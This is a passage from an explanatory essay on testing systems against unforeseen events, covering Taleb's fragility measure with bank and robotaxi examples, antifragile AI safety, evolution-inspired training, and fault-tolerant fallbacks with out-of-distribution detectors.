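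Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method that searches for sets of related images on which a better ordinary score no longer means a better score under distribution shift. They found such sets in widely used benchmarks.

Stanford HAI relays advice to prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line and to be wary of averages over several data sets. Lacking this pattern does not prove that a benchmark is good, since one with random labels would lack it too. Test builders also need to identify the misleading cue and include cases where relying on it leads to the wrong answer. They can do this only for cues that someone has noticed, such as a chest tube.

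### Measuring how fast losses grow

Taleb and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't depend on predicting the next shock. Testers estimate the loss at three evenly spaced sizes of shock and compare the average of the two outer losses with the middle one:

H = (loss from smaller shock + loss from larger shock) ÷ 2 − loss from middle shock

Suppose two banks would each lose $30 million if house prices fell by 10 percent:

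| Fall in house prices | Bank A's loss | Bank B's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | $10 million | $20 million |
| 10% | $30 million | $30 million |
| 12% | $100 million | $40 million |
| Average of 8% and 12% | $55 million | $30 million |
| H | $25 million | 0 |

A stress test at 10 percent alone would not distinguish the banks. But Bank A's losses accelerate as the shock grows, so a slightly larger shock would increase them much more than a slightly smaller one would reduce them. This makes Bank A fragile, and testers can see that without knowing how likely any of the three shocks is.

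The measure can also detect fragility despite some errors in the model behind it. If the model overstates every loss by half, Bank A's H rises to $37.5 million but still indicates fragility. Taleb and colleagues compare this to measuring a child with an inaccurate tape, which gives the wrong height but still shows that the child is growing. The comparison holds only under certain conditions. For example, the model must err in the same direction throughout.

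They applied the measure to a stress test of 12 large US banks, using a scenario with almost no economic growth from 2012 to 2016. Bank 6's capital ratio fell by 15.1 percentage points, the second-largest drop, and Bank 4's by only 2.8. The researchers then made credit growth, credit losses and income somewhat worse or better than in the scenario. Bank 4's ratio fell by a further 10.9 points in the worse case and recovered by 4.2 in the better one, compared with 3.1 and 1.7 for Bank 6. Bank 4 had looked much safer in the standard test but was far more sensitive to an error in the scenario.

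The same calculation works for the company with 1,000 robotaxis and remote workers who can answer 600 requests an hour:

| Requests per moving car per hour | Cars stopped |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | About 0 |
| 0.5 | About 0 |
| 0.8 | 250 |
| 1 | 400 |
| 2 | 700 |
| 3 | 800 |

At 0.5 requests an hour, the middle value, no cars are stopped, but the outer values average 125 stopped cars, so H gives a warning before any car is stuck. The warning applies to any event that makes cars request help more often, including unlisted ones. It doesn't cover events that cause harm in another way, such as a map error that sends cars onto a railway line.

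The result also depends on the point at which testers calculate H. Around two requests an hour, the outer values average 600 and the middle one is 700, so H is −100. Most of the company's cars are already stuck at that rate, yet the negative H on its own would suggest that the company benefits from variation. Taleb and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation with other sizes of shock, and caution that testers should never claim to know the whole curve. For example, losses that rise evenly up to 12 percent could still jump at 13 percent.

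### Antifragile AI safety

Taleb calls things that improve under shocks "antifragile". In *Position: AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective*, Jin and Lee (2025) argue that AI developers should aim for antifragile systems instead of certifying a system once against a fixed test. They treat the claim "We passed the robustness test!" as a warning sign. They want developers to keep exposing systems to new stresses under controlled conditions, and to replace fixed leaderboards with tests that grow as people discover new failures.

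Their argument starts from the difference between the real world and what developers believe about it. They define a gap:

gap = value of the best possible behaviour − value of the behaviour that developers believe is best

Both values refer to real-world results. Jin and Lee call a system antifragile if the average gap falls over successive updates, and fragile if it rises. They prove that in any setting with at least three states and two steps, people could hold mistaken beliefs under which a disastrous plan looks best. This shows that such failures are possible, which is weaker than their claim that they are inevitable.

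The average can also hide a recent increase in the gap. If the gap is 20, 10, 5 and then 8, the running average is 20, 15, 11.7 and 10.8. The average keeps falling even though the last update widened the gap, so developers should also look at the latest gap.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows the best possible behaviour in the real world. Jin and Lee let developers substitute the best model of the world they can build, but an event missing from that model will not affect the measured gap. They acknowledge that antifragility is hard to measure and that designing systems to achieve it is an open problem.

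Developers can measure how often a system fails the first time it is tested on each new group of events. If the failure rate falls from 30 to 20 to 12 percent over three updates, training on earlier events is probably helping the system handle new ones. This comparison is valid only if the groups are similarly difficult and developers record each result before training on the new events.

### Knightian uncertainty and evolution

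Lehman and colleagues object to machine learning's usual way of preparing for the future, which they call "anticipate-and-train". Developers collect the situations they expect, add variations, train one system on all of them and release it. The standard mathematics behind this approach assumes that conditions after release will match those in training. Lehman and colleagues connect what the approach leaves out to Knight's idea of uncertainty, by which they mean events that nobody has imagined. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, instead applies the term to outcomes that people can imagine.

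As an alternative, Lehman and colleagues point to evolution, which they describe as "diversify-and-filter". It produces many different organisms, and unexpected changes eliminate those that can't cope. The survivors can be very robust. Zebra mussels, for example, reached the Great Lakes from Europe in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s and spread rapidly through waters unlike those they had evolved in.

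The mussels are weaker evidence than they seem, because people notice the species that thrive in a new place and not the ones that die on arrival. Evolution also produces robustness through extinctions, but a robotaxi company can't let real accidents eliminate its worst software.

Lehman and colleagues suggest training many systems that handle ordinary conditions in different ways, then discarding those that fail on unusual test cases. This filtering could happen in simulation. Researchers could then compare the surviving systems with a conventionally trained one on events absent from both training and filtering. If the survivors failed less often for the same training cost, that would support the approach. Lehman and colleagues don't report such an experiment, and they ask how to meaningfully measure robustness to events people can't fully anticipate.

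### Limiting the damage

Safety engineers can make progress without answering that question. They assume that some failures will get past every test, and design the system so that those failures do less harm. This is called fault tolerance. A car that slows from 40 to 20 miles per hour when its software can't reliably identify what is ahead has a quarter of its original kinetic energy, which would reduce the harm from hitting almost anything, listed or not. A company can also install new software in 50 cars before the other 950, so that an unknown fault can't stop the whole fleet at once.

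Many of these protections work only if the system detects that something is unfamiliar, and its confidence can be a poor guide to that. Lehman and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies mushrooms by cap size and thickness. A new species may resemble the edible ones in the model's training data and still be deadly, so the safe choice is not to eat it.

Testers can measure how often a detector flags unfamiliar inputs and how often it raises a false alarm. Suppose one trip in 10,000 includes an event that the driving software can't handle, the detector flags 90 percent of these events, and the fallback then works 95 percent of the time. In a million trips, about 86 of the 100 events end safely. But if the detector raises a false alarm on 1 percent of ordinary trips, it causes about 10,000 unnecessary stops. The alarms may also come all at once, such as on the first morning of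 snow in a city, and overwhelm the remote workers.

Developers can tune a detector to a list as easily as they can tune a driving system to one. The detector's test should therefore include kinds of unfamiliar input that its developers haven't seen. Even then, the resulting figure of 90 percent may be too optimistic for events nobody could think of.

The fallback is easier to test, because testers can trigger it by fault injection. As Lehman and colleagues emphasise, a system can detect something new without having a suitable response. The safe response also depends on the place, since stopping is usually sensible on a quiet street but not on a level crossing. Testers should trigger the fallback at random moments as well as in planned scenarios, because random triggers may occur in places that the engineers overlooked.

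If varied trials produce no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the fallback's failure rate, but only for the conditions tested. A real emergency may also impair the fallback. A flood can interfere with the cameras and cover the place where the car would have pulled over, so some trials should combine the trigger with blocked cameras, a lost connection or nowhere safe to stop.
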